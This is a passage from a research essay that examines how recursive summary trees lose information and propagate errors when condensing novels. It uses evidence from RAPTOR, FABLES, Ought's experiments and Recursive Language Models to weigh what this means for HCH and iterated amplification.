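| Zahn and Chana, project decisions | 91% after 1 compaction | 75% after 3 | 46% |

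The loss slowed in every row but the last, so extrapolating from a single early measurement would have overestimated the loss over a long chain. The 4% in the translation chains is weak evidence of stability, because hardly anything was left to lose and a few vague claims may match the original by chance.

In Zahn and Chana's experiment, by contrast, the later step lost more. The first compaction shortened the text 9-fold and lost 9% of the decisions. The second shortened it by less than a further 2-fold but lost about a third of the remaining decisions. In the human chains, too, facts were less likely to survive each successive halving. The difference between the two groups of results may depend on whether the text must keep shrinking. If it must, the early steps can remove padding, but the later ones have to remove content. If its length stays roughly the same, the details most easily lost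 disappear early, and the rest are more likely to survive.

If that is right, a running summary should behave more like the chains that slowed down, which would fit the sign of a steady state in Chang and colleagues' results. A summary tree shrinks the text at every level, so its last merges could be the most damaging. But the evidence for this comes from two experiments with shrinking texts, neither of which merged anything, and a tree has only three or four levels where the pattern could appear.

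### Inspecting the nodes of a tree

Direct checks of a tree's intermediate summaries are rare. The most relevant check comes from *RAPTOR* (2024), a system that builds a tree of summaries so that a question-answering model can search both details and overviews. It groups passages by similarity of meaning, so one summary may draw on distant parts of a story. On average, GPT-3.5 Turbo condensed about seven texts into a 131-token summary, a little over a quarter of their combined length.

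The developers checked 150 nodes from 40 stories by hand. Six of them (4%) contained hallucinations, meaning statements that the text being summarized didn't support. None of the six errors had spread to the parent nodes, one level up. Most were minor additions or wrong inferences. In the published example, the summary describes a character called Ajor as the sister of another, Co-Tan, which the passage doesn't support.

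This is encouraging for trees because it suggests that merging can remove errors as well as pass them on. A parent summary has to drop most of what its children contain, and minor inventions are easy to drop. But the sample contained only six errors. If four in ten hallucinations normally reached the parent, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the six did. The check also didn't cover omissions, which later merges are less able to fix.

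The 4% figure is also hard to reconcile with FABLES, where readers judged 11.3% of the claims in GPT-3.5 Turbo's merged book summaries unfaithful. A 131-token summary contains several claims, so errors in 4% of nodes imply that well under 4% of claims were wrong. Part of the difference could come from what each group checked. RAPTOR's developers compared a node with the texts directly below it, so a node that faithfully repeated an error from its children would pass. The FABLES readers compared the final summary with the book. Hand checks can also miss many errors, as Subbiah and colleagues found.

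## What the results say about amplification trees

Summary trees lose information and sometimes add errors. HCH and iterated amplification share only some features of these trees, so whether these problems count against amplification depends on which features cause them.

### What passes between the nodes

In HCH, a person consults simulated copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. The definition doesn't limit the length of the messages or rule out the copies looking things up.

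Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a project page from a nonprofit that ran experiments with human participants, describes a more concrete version. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own. The project asked whether such a group could solve hard problems through "small and mostly context-free contributions". Two levels of delegation put 10,000 assistants at the bottom, with 2,500 hours between them, enough to read a novel about 200 times at the pace of the 2021 labelers. The bottleneck is therefore getting what all those readers learned into one person's 15 minutes, rather than reading capacity.

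Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses "Read this book and tell me why x did y" as its first sample task. Workers who can exchange only plain text can't hand over a whole book, so the taxonomy adds pointers, which are labels that stand for a text without containing it. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unread. The first worker might see a few sentences of the book and a pointer to the rest, so this design gives workers access to the source text. Another addition lets a worker send follow-up messages to the same assistant.

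Christiano and colleagues also let the coordinator consult the source, and their experiments show why the order of questions matters. In one task the source is a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of up to 64 items to another, and the question is where item x ends up after many applications. The coordinator, a short program standing in for a person, uses the identity

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

The coordinator asks where x lands after k applications of σ, then asks where that item lands after k more. It needs the first answer to write the second question. It can also look up a single application of σ directly, and the result is always correct. When the answers it receives are inconsistent or inconclusive, it returns a question mark instead of guessing. The coordinator never sees the whole source, but the model answering its subquestions does.

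Supporters of amplification have considered both narrow and wide limits on how much a node may read. Short messages are easier for a model to learn to handle and leave less room for manipulative text, while longer ones can carry more of what the parent node needs. In 15 minutes, a person can easily read a 2,048-token call from the 2021 summary tree, but only a small fraction of a million-token call.

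### A fixed program in place of a questioner

Wu and colleagues wrote out both the general procedure and the book procedure as code. In the general procedure, a model receives a task along with any subtasks and answers so far, and either requests one more subtask or responds. In the book procedure, a fixed program makes that choice, and the model only responds.

| | Summary tree | Amplification designs |
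|---|---|---|
| Who splits the task | A fixed program | The person or model at the node |
| What goes down | A stretch of text, always with the same instruction | A question written for that assistant |
| What comes up | One short summary | An answer, possibly with pointers to longer texts |
| Follow-up questions | None | Possible, and they can depend on earlier answers |
| Parent's view of the source | None | Can open parts of it |
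| If the answers conflict | The parent writes a summary anyway | The parent can ask again or report failure |

Not every amplification design has everything in the right-hand column, and plain recursion has no pointers or follow-ups to the same assistant.

A sceptic can still draw a lesson from the books that applies to amplification, which also relies on readers and judges who each see only part of the problem. Summarizing in stages loses information, and by the data processing inequality a parent node that sees only its children's answers can't recover it. When a node drops a clue, nothing in its input shows that the detail was a clue, so someone judging that node alone would have no reason to object.

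Summary trees are a weak special case of amplification because they lack most of the features that are supposed to make it work. But this doesn't show that adding the missing features would help, and researchers have tested only some of them so far.

### Giving every node the question

Wu and colleagues tried adding one missing feature, sending a question down the tree, and this raised the number of correct answers from 10 to 29 out of 100. They did not retrain the summarizer, but only told it in each prompt to answer the question from the passage or, if it couldn't, to summarize whatever was relevant to the question.

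If these were independent samples, chance would produce a gap of at least 19 in fewer than one in a thousand tries. Bias is a bigger worry, because Wu and colleagues graded this small sample themselves and don't report hiding which texts came from which kind of tree. Counting partial answers leaves less room for generosity about what is "correct", and it narrows the gap to 15.

The experiment gives the reply some support, because the model and the way of splitting the book stayed the same. Nodes keep more of what matters when they are told what the parent node needs. But the 10 of 100 is a poor measure of damage from staging, because a 200-word summary written in one pass by someone who hadn't seen the question would also fail to answer most questions about a novel. The experiment didn't include a single call with both the whole book and the question, which was impossible with GPT-3's context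 window.

The question-guided trees also failed to give even a partial answer to 63 questions. Some of these failures came from the questions themselves, a substantial share of which seemed to be about a different book. If a fifth of the questions were, the trees answered 29 of the remaining 80, or 36%. The model's weakness and its lack of training in a skill it needed could explain much of the rest, but so could the features the trees still lacked.

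One of those features is the dependent question. In the Ruth Pell novel, nobody can ask how Dennis faked the charts before learning that he faked them. A questioner at the top of the tree could learn this from a first pass, then send down a second question asking what each passage reveals about Dennis's work. The answer from the chapter 3 leaf would now include the fact that he dredges the channel. This would take two passes through 200 leaves, and Wu and colleagues already considered one extra pass per question quite a lot of work. The extra work is less of a problem for iterated amplification, which uses the tree to produce training examples for a model that later answers without it.

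A theme that builds slowly would be harder to recover. If no one at the top of the tree suspects that two sisters are growing apart, no one will ask about it. A general question about which relationships change might not help either, because they change little in any single passage.

### Judging each node against its direct input

Labelers in the 2021 project judged each merged summary only against the texts given to the model, so the final summary of a book could be bad even if the work at each step was good.

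Suppose a leaf summary wrongly says that Ruth, rather than the other pilot, lied at the inquiry. The leaf's judge has the passage and might catch the error. If it doesn't, the next judge up has only the leaf summaries, so it will call a parent summary accurate even if that summary repeats the error. It would mark down a parent that got the story right, because that parent would contradict its input. So even if every merge is perfectly accurate, the final summary is only guaranteed to be as accurate as the leaf summaries it draws on.

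Coverage doesn't have even that guarantee. If the five most important events of a novel all happen in one passage, and its leaf summary has room for two, the model keeps the best two and drops three that matter more than anything in most other chapters. Meanwhile, the leaf summary of a quiet chapter uses its space to describe a picnic. Each summary is the best choice for its own passage, and its judge should rate it that way.

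Ought describes the same danger in amplification, where every worker acts sensibly but nobody sees the big picture and some failures go unnoticed. A proposed remedy called reflection turns the whole tree of questions and answers into data that other workers can inspect. VeriTrail does a limited form of this by tracing a claim down a saved summary tree. Ought points out that reflection may be circular, since workers who can't solve a complex problem in small pieces may not be able to inspect a large computation in small pieces either.

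Wu and colleagues considered giving each node access to the book's text, but did not try it. Each node's task would then have been to summarize the entire stretch of the book below it, using the lower summaries only as aids. The score for the final summary would have measured how well it summarized the book itself. They thought this would work especially well if the model could also answer questions about the text.

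This would fix the accusation against Ruth only if someone looked it up, and a smooth, consistent summary gives a judge no particular reason to. Random checks would help a little. If a summary makes 20 claims and one is false, checking five at random finds it a quarter of the time. That assumes the checker judges each claim correctly, which people and models often fail to do with fiction. Omissions are even harder to catch, because the judge has no claim to look up.

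### Human judges who see one step

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested local judgment directly, using Roger Ebert's film reviews instead of novels. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, such as a subclaim and its quotations. The claim passed if the judges accepted every step.

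Of these 49 trees, 25 were for false claims, so rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. Accuracy was 69% with the full trees, 65% with claims supported by quotations alone, and 55% with bare claims. These figures are optimistic because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' opinions after seeing the data. Under three other rules, accuracy with the full trees was between 55% and 67%. The results also don't establish that the extra level helped.

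The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which suggested teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were adults, but only through scattered remarks that a 200-character quotation couldn't convey. This is much like the leaf summary that turned an invitation to dance into a marriage proposal, except that here someone who had read the whole text was trying to correct the misreading.

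Another review conveyed approval through the scenes it described, and no single sentence praised the film much. Under one scoring rule, judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims, and ambiguous or indirect evidence contributed to six of these errors. Ought expected larger trees to handle such cases better but hadn't tested this.

In one respect, this study is stronger evidence against local judgment than anything from the book summaries, because the nodes were people, and experts who knew the whole text had chosen both the split and the evidence. But the study was small and exploratory, and the judges disagreed widely with one another. They also could not ask for the surrounding paragraph.

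### Calls that can return to the full text

Recent systems let a model return to the original text. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one that stores the input as a variable in a programming environment. The main model starts with little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to read or search any part of the text, which it can do at any point before it answers. The code can also call a model on as many pieces as needed and save the results in further variables. With one level of recursion, these calls go to an ordinary model, while more levels allow the called model to run code and make further calls itself.

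The experiments cover four tasks. CodeQA asks multiple-choice questions about collections of program files. BrowseComp-Plus requires combining facts from a few documents out of 1,000. OOLONG requires classifying nearly every entry in a long list and combining the results, and OOLONG-Pairs does the same for pairs of entries. The methods compared include compaction (repeated summarization).

| Model and method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
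|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single call | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, stored text, no sub-calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5, stored text, one level | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, stored text, three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, single call | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, compaction | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
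| Qwen3-Coder, stored text, no sub-calls | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, stored text, one level | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, stored text, three levels | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The single-call scores on the first two tasks are low partly because of inputs that didn't fit in the context window. The GPT-5 rows also make compaction look weaker than it is, because the compacting was done with the much smaller GPT-5-nano to save money, so the Qwen rows are a fairer guide.

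For Qwen, replacing compaction with access to the stored text raised the CodeQA score by 16 points and the BrowseComp-Plus score by 8, even without sub-calls. On these tasks the answer depends on a small part of the input, and a model that can go back to that part doesn't have to guess in advance what to keep. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on almost every line, access alone brought no gain. Adding sub-calls put Qwen about four points ahead of compaction, which is only two tasks out of 50. Summarizing a novel is more like OOLONG, because important material can be anywhere.

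On OOLONG-Pairs, by contrast, GPT-5 scored close to zero in a single call, even though the inputs are only 32,000 tokens and fit in that call. Splitting up the work raised the score to 58.0, and deeper recursion raised it to 76.0. This is encouraging for amplification, because many limited calls did far better than one call with the whole text. But code can combine labels and pairs exactly, whereas merging summaries means rewriting prose.

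Source access also doesn't stop errors from spreading. Three levels of calls lowered Qwen's OOLONG score from 48.0 to 32.0, although its BrowseComp-Plus score rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen's frequent syntax errors, which extra levels carry into the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 and found that deeper recursion led to redundant sub-calls and badly formatted output.

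Letting a model choose how to split a task is also not always better than using a fixed program. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems with interdependent parts. A single call solved 38.7% of them, and the recursive version solved 50.6%. However, recursion lowered the score from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. With hints about how to divide the problems, the recursive version beat the single call in every subject and solved 65.6% overall. A model that divides a problem badly can do worse than one that doesn't divide it at all. Cutting a novel into consecutive chunks is crude, but it ensures that the model reads every page.

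None of the main tests asks for a summary of a book. The system's instructions do include an example where the model reads a Harry Potter book section by section and keeps notes toward answering one question, which is a form of incremental updating. A recursive model asked for a plain summary could easily write a program that builds an ordinary summary tree, with the usual losses unless it goes back to check the text. Access to the source has not helped much in other systems. Attaching source passages to merge steps brought only modest gains on novels, and coding agents did no better when they had a file of their old context. Recursive models may benefit more from this access because they start with almost none of the text and have to consult it.

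A recursive design doesn't guarantee access to the source. In the design studied in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a child call works on a subproblem in its own context and returns only the answer. If the parent hasn't seen the child's source material, it has to rely on that answer, much as a merge step relies on the summaries it combines.

### How far the comparison holds

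Summarizing novels is an unusual test of amplification, partly because there is no single correct summary to check against. In mathematics or programming, a parent can often check an answer that it couldn't have found itself. A parent that merges summaries can't confirm from them alone that Dennis is Ruth's brother, and no test can settle whether her childhood belongs in the summary. Trees for checkable problems should therefore catch more of their own errors than summary trees do.

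But Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification for tasks that lack an external measure of success, such as choosing between two designs for a public transit system. That choice requires deciding which risks are acceptable and how to weigh costs against benefits. Summarizing a novel requires the same kind of judgment about what matters, while OOLONG's questions have correct answers fixed in advance. So recursive models' gains on OOLONG may overstate how much access to the source would help with the tasks that motivated amplification.

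Tasks also differ in how much of the input they need. Explaining why Ruth testified might take three passages, and estimating the cost of a rail line might take a dozen figures, which nodes can copy upward exactly. A book summary draws on the whole book and keeps one token in several hundred, so heavy loss is unavoidable. Searching a design for its worst risk falls in between. The answer may be short, but the detail that reveals it can look harmless on its own page, like a clue in a mystery.

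Amplification can also succeed with a tree that loses some information, as long as several coordinated copies of a model do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that 10% better would be enough. The model that learns from the group may end up treating the problem as a whole, without the tree's structure. In their experiments, larger problems were slightly harder to get right because they needed several correct subanswers, but the model still learned to solve the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. However, a hand-written program supplied the decompositions, and they say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose real tasks.

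The evidence from books is mixed on whether a tree of calls does better than a single call. Merging summaries helped Llama 3.1 cover more of a long novel, but it did not make individual statements more reliable, and on shorter texts GPT-4o was more faithful in one call. A model trained to imitate such a tree could learn to include more of the story and also to repeat the tree's false statements. Extra rounds of amplification would reduce those false statements only if a group of copies caught more errors than a single copy, and results from summary trees haven't shown that it does.
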